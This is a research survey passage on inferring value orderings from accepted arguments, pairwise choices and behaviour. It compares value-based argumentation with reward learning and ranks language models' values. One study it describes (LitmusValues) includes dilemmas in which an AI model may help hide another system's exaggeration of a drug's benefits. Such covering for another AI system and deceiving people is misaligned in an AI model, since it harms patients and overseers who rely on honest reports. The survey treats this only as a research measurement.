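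The first two experiments used a version of the insulin case with Martina in place of Hal. Its four arguments were that Martina may take the insulin because her life depends on it, that she may not because it is Carla's property, that she may if she replaces it, and that she need not replace it if she is too poor. The students reported which values each argument promoted, how important those values were, which arguments defeated which, and which arguments won the debate. The table shows how often different methods predicted whether a student would choose an argument as a winner:

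| Basis for the prediction | First experiment (64 students) | Second experiment (62 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based argumentation | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| Dung's theory, without values | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Values alone, ignoring attacks | 71.9% | 62.9% |
| What most students said | about 75% | about 74% |

The first three methods used each student's own answers about values or defeats. The figures for value-based argumentation include only students who gave each argument at most one value. The last row, which is not from the paper, gives the result of making the same prediction for every student. That prediction was chosen with hindsight, but the result still suggests that knowing a student's values added little to knowing what students generally thought.

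In the second experiment, 19 of the 62 students added an argument or comment of their own, and 11 of these opposed the claim that Martina need not replace the insulin. An observer who doesn't know about such an objection may attribute a student's verdict to the wrong preference.

The third experiment tested more directly how preferences affect attacks. Its 56 students read an argument that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible, then an objection that the evidence cannot be used because it was obtained illegally. The objection attacks the first argument and is not itself attacked, so in value-based argumentation every audience must accept it, even one that ranks evidence above legality. But 45% of the students accepted only the argument for conviction, 27% only the objection, and 14% both.

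Nine students agreed with the intended labels and ranked evidence above legality. According to the theory, they should have accepted both arguments, but eight accepted only the argument for conviction. Bodanza and Freidin suggest that a preference may reverse an attack instead of cancelling it, as in the reversal rule from preference-based argumentation. FIND AUDIENCE would report failure for these eight students, because no accepted argument attacks the objection. Under reversal, an observer would correctly infer from their verdicts that they rank evidence above legality. However, nine students who rated the two values equally also accepted only the argument for conviction, and the observer would wrongly attribute the same preference to them.

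The fourth experiment, with 74 students, suggests that the preferences themselves can shift. Everyone read two criminal cases with the same structure, but the argument that led to conviction in one led to acquittal in the other. About 20% ranked evidence and legality differently in the two cases. The shifts tended to favour whichever value helped the accused, although the numbers were small.

How the students were questioned may explain part of the mismatch with the theory. They had to say which arguments win, but in value-based argumentation, accepting an objection can mean only granting that an action has a drawback. A student might grant that the evidence was illegal and still not say that argument wins. The experiments also covered only two kinds of dispute, and Bodanza and Freidin do not think they refute the theory as an account of how people should reason.

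### The counterarguments people choose

In *Comfort or safety?*, Hadoux and Hunter also found that people tended to choose counterarguments that matched the concerns they ranked higher. Twenty people matched eight concerns, such as health, safety, time and comfort, to 51 arguments about cycling in the city. Another 50 people compared pairs of concerns and chose the most persuasive counterargument to each of six arguments.

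A concern is not quite a value, because opposing arguments can have the same concern. For example, the arguments that cycling improves health and that it exposes cyclists to exhaust fumes both have the concern "health". Hadoux and Hunter also allowed circular preferences, so their results don't show that each person had a consistent ordering.

They then built a chatbot to persuade people to cycle to work. It predicted each person's preferences from their answers to personality and demographic questions, using decision trees trained on the earlier answers. It chose arguments to suit those preferences for 50 people and at random for another 49. The tailored arguments were more persuasive.

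A person's choice of counterargument is easier to interpret than the set of arguments they accept, because the observer doesn't have to work out which attacks succeed. Statistical models of pairwise choice, like those used in AI training, can be fitted directly to these choices. But a person may choose an argument because it is well written or true, regardless of the value it promotes.

### Rankings from choices and written reasons

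Asking people why they made a choice can help with this problem. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extended a method the researchers had published in 2022 and applied it to a public consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave written reasons. Four annotators had already identified the values in these reasons, and the researchers kept the five most common values.

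Their simplest method uses only the points. A value counts as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons participants wrote for that policy mention it. A person's score for a value is the total number of points they gave to policies for which it is relevant. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it came first, or tied for first, for everyone.

Another method corrects the scores using the person's own reasons. If someone's reason for supporting a policy mentions one value but not another that currently ranks higher, the method stops counting that policy towards the higher-ranked value. Suppose a person gives 30 points to letting the market decide, and their written reason mentions only leadership:

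| Value | Score from points alone | Score after the written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose 30 points, which puts leadership above cooperation. The scores from points alone come from the researchers' example, but the written reason does not. The correction assumes that people mention every value that matters to their choice, but they may leave out one that seems too obvious to mention.

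To evaluate the methods, two people who knew the consultation read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged. On those 122, a method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as the method using only points. But counting the values in the reasons did almost as well, so the choices added little. The evaluation also favored methods that used the reasons, because the judges had read them, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

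Liscio and colleagues also tested a way to choose which participants to consult first. They trained a classifier to find values in the written reasons, then selected the people whose points implied a ranking most different from the one their reasons implied. They added the correct labels for those people's reasons to the training data. This worked no better than selecting people at random.

None of these methods uses attacks. They measure how often a value supports what someone chose, which may not show which value the person would put first when two conflict. Someone who constantly mentions cost might still accept a higher cost to protect the landscape.

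### Values and disagreement online

van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, inferred values from what people choose to talk about. They collected 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users and used a classifier to find mentions of ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They took the relative frequency of these mentions as each user's value profile, then tested whether users who disagreed with each other had less similar profiles than users who agreed.

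The researchers ran 100 tests across five discussion groups and different ways of comparing profiles. Only six gave reasonable evidence of a link, five of them in the group about Black Lives Matter, which also had the most diverse profiles. Most of the others suggested there was no link. When 26 people filled in a standard values questionnaire and judged whether they agreed with Reddit posts, most results were inconclusive.

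This is weak evidence against value orderings as an explanation of disagreement, since how often people mention a value may depend more on the topic than on their priorities. People with the same ordering can also disagree about facts, as Coleman and Christie may have done about Hal and Carla. But the results suggest that an observer should not infer a value ordering from how often someone mentions each value.

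### Where value labels come from

Most of these methods need someone to identify the values behind each argument. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 9,324 arguments from sources that included religious texts, newspaper editorials and political discussions. Three crowdworkers checked each argument for 54 values. The dataset was made for ValueEval, a competition to build classifiers that sort arguments into 20 broader categories.

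People define values differently, so the entry *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) gave its classifier definitions of the values as well as the arguments. Another entry, *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Saha and Srihari, 2023), combined three models. The table compares its result with those of the classifiers used for the energy consultation and Reddit. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds.

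| Classifier | Task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and Srihari | 20 value categories in arguments | 0.48 |
| Liscio and colleagues | 5 values in reasons about energy policy | 0.64 |
| van der Meer and colleagues | 10 values in arguments and everyday moral situations | 0.79 |

The scores are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. Classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. When van der Meer and colleagues trained theirs only on arguments, it scored 0.76 on other arguments but 0.46 on the moral situations. Its accuracy on Reddit comments is unknown because they had no labelled ones to test it on.

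These classifiers are small by current standards, and researchers now use large language models for the same job. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide each argument's weight among Schwartz's ten values and averaged several attempts. This suits arguments that promote more than one value, but a weight of 0.6 for security means that security gets 60% of the argument's weight, not that it has a 60% chance of being the right label. They also found that individual speeches in AI-generated debates spread their weight over more values than human speeches did, so single labels may be particularly misleading for AI-generated arguments.

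In the energy consultation, replacing human labels with the classifier's reversed, on average, slightly less than one of the ten pairs of values in a person's ranking. This probably understates the problem, because the classifier had been trained on the same written reasons.

One wrong label can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a council is considering two plans for a town square, a car park that would help businesses (enterprise) and a free sports ground (equality). The only objection to either plan is that it would close the street market. A resident accepts the objection and rejects both plans. If the objection is about poorer families losing cheap food, its value is equality, and it can defeat the car park only if equality ranks above enterprise. If it is about traders losing their living, its value is enterprise, and it can defeat the sports ground only if enterprise ranks above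 equality. Both labels fit the verdicts perfectly, so nothing warns the observer that the label is wrong. (This example and the following calculation are not from the literature.)

If "equality" has an 80% chance of being the right label and "enterprise" is the only alternative, the observer can be only 80% confident that the resident ranks equality higher, even if the verdicts are certain. Asking the resident about the market again doesn't help, because every answer depends on the same label. A similar result from a different debate would raise the observer's confidence to 94% if its label is equally reliable and labelling errors in the two debates are independent.

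## How this compares with preference learning and value learning in AI

Researchers who train AI systems face a similar inverse problem. They can't write down everything people want, so they try to infer it from what people choose or do. Their methods don't need arguments, attacks or value labels, but rely on their own assumptions about how people reason.

### Three inverse problems

In preference learning, the observer sees which of two options people choose, such as the better of two answers from a language model. From these choices, the observer trains a reward model, a program that gives every option a numerical score. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which says that someone chooses x over y with probability

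exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))),

where r(x) and r(y) are the two scores and exp(r) is e (about 2.718) to the power r. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer infers a reward function from someone's actions. The function gives a number to each step the person could take. Ng and Russell's algorithms from 2000 assume that the person acts optimally, and choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Later methods usually assume that people make mistakes but are more likely to choose better actions.

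| | Accepted arguments | Pairwise choices | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | Which arguments an audience accepts | Which of two options someone chooses | What someone does in each situation |
| What the observer infers | A value ordering | A score for each option | A reward for each step |
| What the observer assumes about the reasoner | An attack fails only if the attacked argument's value ranks higher | Higher scores win more often, as the formula says | People take the best action, or take better actions more often |
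| What the observer needs beforehand | Arguments, attacks and value labels | The options | The possible actions and where each one leads |

The assumptions about choices can fail, as can those about attacks. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual way of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to unfinished reasoning. When people judge a half-finished solution, they consider where it could lead and compare it with the best alternative. A promising step may have earned no reward yet, so a model that only adds up rewards would score it too low.

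### Rankings and weights

Reward models and value orderings also differ in what they can express. The ordering a ≻ b ≻ c doesn't determine whether b and c together outweigh a, but numerical weights do. Weights of 5, 3 and 1 give the same ordering as weights of 5, 4 and 3, but a outweighs b and c combined only with the first set.

Objections cannot add up in value-based argumentation, because each attack succeeds or fails by itself. If an audience ranks life above wealth and convenience, no number of objections based on wealth and convenience will defeat an argument based on life. To model an audience that is persuaded by enough small objections together, a modeller would have to combine them into a single argument with its own value. This is also why weights could explain trade secret decisions that no ordering could.

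Weights can also reproduce an ordering. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, each value outweighs all the lower ones combined, so the most important value always determines the result.

Weights also account for amounts, which a ranking doesn't. Knowing that a traveller ranks time above cost isn't enough to tell whether she would pay 50 francs to save one minute. But a weight depends on the units. If we measure time in hours instead of minutes, its weight must be 60 times as large to give the same choices. So a larger weight on time than on cost doesn't by itself show that time matters more.

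### Which rewards fit the same data

Like value orderings, reward functions can be underdetermined. A reward of zero for every step makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever the observer sees. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much remains undetermined even with unlimited data:

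| What the observer sees | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between any two stretches of behaviour, long or short | Only changes to the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy choices between complete courses of behaviour | Some potential shaping, and any change to steps that nobody can reach |
| Choices between complete courses, without noise | The changes in the row above, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and possibly others |
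| Behaviour in which better actions are more likely | Potential shaping, and redistribution between an action's possible outcomes |
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Potential shaping gives each situation a number, called its potential, and changes the reward for each step by adding the new situation's potential and subtracting the old one's. (If later rewards count for less, so does the new potential.) Suppose a commuter gets a reward of 10 for reaching the office. If the station has a potential of 4 and everywhere else has 0, the commuter gets 4 for reaching the station, 6 for going on to the office, and −4 for going back home. The total for getting to work is still 10 by any route, so an observer can't tell from the commuter's behaviour whether the original reward or the shaped one is right.

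An observer can learn more from noisy choices than from perfectly consistent ones. If someone always prefers x to y and y to z, the observer learns only the order. If they choose x over y 73% of the time and y over z 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the gap in value between y and z is twice the gap between x and y. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people made mistakes 10% of the time however close the options were, as in the earlier calculations for the insulin case, their mistakes would contain no information about the strength of their preferences.

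Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. Any reward function that keeps the same actions optimal is good enough for choosing actions in the same environment. A ranking of outcomes alone may not be enough, because it doesn't determine whether to take the middle outcome for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. This problem resembles the question of whether b and c together outweigh a.

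The ambiguity becomes more serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 10 and 0 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 0 and 10, so they explain the same behaviour. If the first outcome later becomes 90% likely, the averages are 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred from behaviour can be wrong by any amount for actions whose outcomes have new probabilities. (Their proof needs rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.)

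This is similar to the insulin case, where six orderings agreed about the whole fragment but disagreed once neither Hal nor Carla had money. In both problems, evidence from different circumstances reduces the ambiguity. But potential shaping changes a reward function without changing the best actions in any environment, whereas two different complete value orderings always disagree about some debate. If one has v ≻ w and the other w ≻ v, they disagree when an argument with value w attacks one with value v. An observer who can choose the debates can therefore, in principle, always identify the ordering.

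### A simulation in which different weights explain the same routes

A simulation based on Shanghai's roads shows how this ambiguity affects the values an observer infers. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated drivers who weighed sustainability (using less fuel), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (saving time), then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights.

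The inferred weights reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, but some were far from the true ones. These are three of the ten combinations, with averages from ten runs:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 |
| 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.62, 0.01, 0.38 |

Cars use less fuel on the faster roads, so sustainability and efficiency tend to favour the same routes. The program can therefore shift weight between these two values without changing the route.

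In the six of ten combinations where all three true weights differed, the average inferred weights were in the right order, although the amounts were wrong. (This comparison is not from the paper.) An observer who wanted only the ordering would have succeeded. However, the true weights were widely spaced, and the program had the drivers' complete decision rules rather than a sample of their journeys.

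### When the way of reasoning is unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn their preferences into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation but must infer both the planner and the reward function.

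Every reward function then fits, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Even an observer who knows all the behaviour can therefore explain it in absurd ways:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves like this.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the largest immediate penalty.

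Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior has an opposite that also fits the behavior. A chess player who keeps winning may want to win and be good at it, or may want to lose and be terrible at losing.

Simplicity, the usual scientific reason for rejecting such explanations, can't rule them out here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Given any explanation, a few extra instructions can compute the behaviour it predicts and build one of the listed absurd explanations from that behaviour, so the absurd explanations are almost as short as the shortest possible one. Reversing a sensible explanation takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't rule out the reversed version either.

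The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. The further claim that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail a sensible explanation needs. For example, it must specify how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the observed behaviour doesn't settle those details.

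They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

The same problem arises for value orderings. Suppose one audience ranks life above property and follows the usual rule for attacks. Another ranks property above life, and for this audience an attack fails when the attacked argument's value ranks lower than the attacker's. The two audiences accept the same arguments in every debate about life and property. The reversed rule is no more complicated than the usual one, so we can't tell the audiences apart by choosing the simpler rule. (This example is not from the literature.) Even in the single-attack debate discussed earlier, different reductions allowed different preferences.

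Value-based argumentation avoids the impossibility result by fixing the rule in advance. This normative assumption is reasonable, because someone who always sided with one value over another would hardly count as ranking it lower. But people may use another sensible rule, as the students who seemed to reverse attacks did. An observer could allow for a short list of plausible rules, which would leave much less ambiguity than allowing every possible planner.

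### Learning the values of groups of people

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied preference learning to real choices about train travel. It used data from 388 people in Switzerland, each of whom chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

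Their program learned a score for each route on each value, then looked for groups of people who weighed these scores similarly. It repeatedly assigned each person to the group whose weights best explained their choices, then adjusted each group's weights to fit its members. Random changes helped it to escape from poor solutions. With three groups, ten runs gave these averages and standard deviations:

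| Average group size | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 ± 0.16 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.14 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.89 ± 0.08 | 0.06 ± 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups were also consistent with information the program had not used. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shopping trips were twice as common in the group that cared most about cost as in the whole sample.

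The evidence for exactly three groups is weaker. The program always used as many groups as it was allowed. Two groups scored best on the researchers' own index, but they chose three because two explained the choices little better than one. A single set of weights explained 80.7% of choices, compared with 84.5% for three. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the program could put each person in the group that fitted them best.

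The large weight on comfort is also hard to interpret. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains. For these comparisons, the researchers let the program use whichever definition of "more comfortable" best explained people's choices. They suggest this may be why the single set of weights put 0.99 on comfort.

The scores have no natural units either. The program could multiply every comfort score by ten and divide the comfort weights by ten without changing any prediction. A weight of 0.92 on comfort and 0.05 on cost therefore doesn't prove that comfort matters more than cost. Comparisons between groups are safer because all the groups use the same scores. (This point about units is not from the paper.)

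A later version handles sequences of decisions and asks people for new comparisons as it learns. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues tested it on simulated people whose weights they knew in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Fifteen firefighters had five different sets of weights, and the program found four or five groups in each of ten runs. It predicted 96.8% of new comparisons correctly. In a driving simulation, 28 drivers had 14 different sets of weights. The program found only four to six groups but still predicted 90.8% of new comparisons correctly, so it can predict accurately while missing many of the differences between people.

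### What verdicts on arguments add

Suppose a traveller chooses a train that is faster and more comfortable but costs more. If a single value decided the choice, time or comfort must rank above cost. This rules out only two of the six possible orderings, the ones with cost at the top.

Now suppose the observer also asks about three arguments. One says that she should take the train because it is faster, and another that she should take it because it is more comfortable. The third says that she should not take it because it costs more, and it attacks both of the others. She accepts the arguments about comfort and cost but rejects the one about speed. Comfort must then rank above cost, and cost above time, so her verdicts reveal the whole ordering: comfort ≻ cost ≻ time. (This example is not from the literature.)

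The choice showed only which side she favored. Her verdicts also show which reasons she still accepted after the objection. She accepted the objection too, so she was not simply indifferent to the price.

To get this information, somebody must write out the arguments, identify the attacks and label the values. Pairwise choices are much easier to collect, and a reward model can predict them without the reasons behind them. But drawing conclusions about values still requires some of this work. In the train study, for example, the researchers had to define what counted as saving time, saving money and comfort.

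The reasons people give may also be rationalisations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe moral intuitions as quick feelings that something is good or bad, with moral reasoning coming later. If the traveller chose the train for comfort but tells her employer, and perhaps herself, that she wanted to save time, the observer will infer the wrong ordering. Asking her again won't help, since she will probably give the same reason.

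Liscio and colleagues, who estimated people's values from a consultation on energy policy, rely on the philosophical view that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". If someone reaches a choice by weighing values, those values should appear in the reasons they give. But this doesn't cover people who choose first and look for reasons afterwards. A better test is to infer an ordering from the arguments someone accepts, then use it to predict choices they haven't been asked to justify. An ordering that fails this test may still predict which arguments they will defend in public.

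### From choices to written principles

Another approach summarises people's choices in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with pairs of AI answers and people's choices between them. A language model suggests principles that might explain the choices. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them against the data and discards those that do badly. It returns a short list of principles, called a constitution. The method aims to find the list, up to a given length, that leads a language model to reproduce as many of the choices as possible.

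Such principles are easier to read than a reward model's scores, and nobody has to choose the values beforehand. But the list doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict, so the language model applying it has to choose. Any ranking of the principles therefore depends partly on that model, and a different model might choose differently.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) adds a step in which a language model revises principles that often give the wrong answer. The model is given comparisons that a principle gets wrong and others that it gets right, then adds conditions or exceptions to correct the errors without creating new ones. Each principle can have at most 20 words. Chorley and Bench-Capon refined their theories of court cases in a similar way, and both methods share a risk that enough exceptions can make a principle or theory fit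 decisions it doesn't explain.

### Ranking the values of language models

Researchers also infer value rankings for language models. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called LitmusValues. A language model wrote 3,000 dilemmas for the test about risky behaviour by AI systems, each with two possible actions. The same model labelled the values that support each action, choosing from 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and care. People who checked 150 of the dilemmas gave the labels an average of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the values supported the actions.

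When a model chooses an action, Chiu and colleagues count the choice as a win for the values behind that action over the values behind the alternative. They turn these results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Elo is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale.

In one of their examples, an AI model can report that another system has exaggerated a drug's benefits, or help hide this. Truthfulness supports reporting it, while collaboration and the protection of sick children support hiding it. If the model hides it, collaboration and protection are each counted as beating truthfulness, although protection alone may have decided the choice. As with court decisions, the choice shows only that the two values together outweighed truthfulness. Using many dilemmas helps if the values appear in different combinations, but a value that often appears beside a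 more important one will rank too high.

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values they put first. The resulting rankings had little in common with those from the dilemmas, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.32. Privacy ranked 14th for both models when they were asked directly but first in their dilemma choices.

The rankings from choices were more consistent than those from direct answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 for its choices and 0.55 for its direct answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.63. But the scores aren't quite comparable, because Chiu and colleagues measured consistency across five subject areas for choices and across five wordings of the question for direct answers.

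The rankings also depended on who was affected. Across ten models, justice ranked on average 6.9 places higher when it concerned people than when it concerned other AI systems, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower. A single ranking doesn't show these differences, just as a single value of "life" didn't distinguish Hal's life from Carla's.

The choice of dilemmas limits what a ranking can show. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses twelve pairs of opposing values from Schwartz's theory. Four of the ten values conflict only with one another, and so do the other six. Even if the answers gave a complete ordering within each group, there would be 210 ways to combine the two orderings into one. (This count is not from the paper.)

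### How stable the models' rankings are

A ranking is more useful if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rewording the parts of a medical case that concerned values changed fewer than 9% of three models' decisions, compared with about 3% when the researchers repeated the same case. Reversing the values in the case, such as which treatment the patient wanted, changed decisions much more often.

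Other changes had larger effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. In 37.9% of the disputes, small edits to the text made no difference, but telling the story from another point of view changed the verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding emotional pictures or stories unrelated to the question shifted judgments by 30% or more in some cases.

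A change in verdict doesn't always mean that a model's values are unstable. A story told by the person accused of wrongdoing may suggest different facts from one told by a stranger, and different facts can lead to different verdicts under the same value ordering. This doesn't explain a verdict that changes when an irrelevant picture is added.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context (the model's supposed use) moved items in a model's rankings about three times as far as rewording the question did. An observer who tests only different wordings could therefore conclude that a ranking is stable when it holds for just one use of the model. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) similarly reports that a model can answer reworded questions consistently and still change its position when a proposal is put in the negative.

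Rankings can be more stable than the judgments based on them. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), models' rankings of moral priorities correlated at 0.88 on average across language conditions, but the models judged the same behaviour more leniently in Chinese. Their threshold for condemning someone had moved, and a value ordering can't represent that change.

### Combining argumentation with reward learning

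A search for recent work found several projects that combine argumentation with learning, but none that infers a value ordering from accepted arguments. Zaninotto and colleagues know of only one other line of research on the inverse problem for preferences between arguments, by Mahesar and colleagues. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) addresses the forward problem, using people's preferences to set the initial strengths of arguments.

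Two projects use arguments to train language models. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a factual claim. Another model scores the arguments, and the system uses a formal theory of argumentation to calculate the claim's strength from the scores. The first model gets a higher reward when the calculated strength leads to the right verdict. This teaches the first model to write useful arguments, but the calculation doesn't take anyone's values into account.

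*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model on moral arguments it had scored itself made its verdicts more consistent but only slightly less dependent on who told the story. On difficult dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. In 44% of disputes, the trained model sided with whichever person told the story, compared with 45.3% before training. Giving the original model four carefully chosen examples instead reduced these figures further, to 2.1% and 26.8%.

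The closest project to the inverse problem infers beliefs instead of values. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) analysed conversations in which 184 people discussed with an AI assistant whether an imaginary venue was suitable for a company event. In each round, people rated their confidence in the assistant's argument and chose a counterargument. Their program, Persona, starts by giving every possible set of beliefs the same probability. After each argument, it corrects the person's stated confidence for their tendency to overstate or understate probabilities. It then adjusts the probabilities of the belief sets so that those in which the argument holds have a total probability equal to the corrected confidence.

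An observer could use the same method with value orderings in place of beliefs. If someone accepts A1 in the insulin case and the observer is 90% sure of the verdict, the result matches the earlier calculation using Bayes' rule. But if an independent test of LH ≻ WC gives the same result, the method leaves the probability of that preference at 90%, whereas Bayes' rule raises it. Persona's method treats each confidence rating as a replacement for the previous one, which suits beliefs that change during a conversation. An observer who wants to combine several verdicts about a fixed value ordering should use Bayes' rule. (This comparison is not from the paper.)
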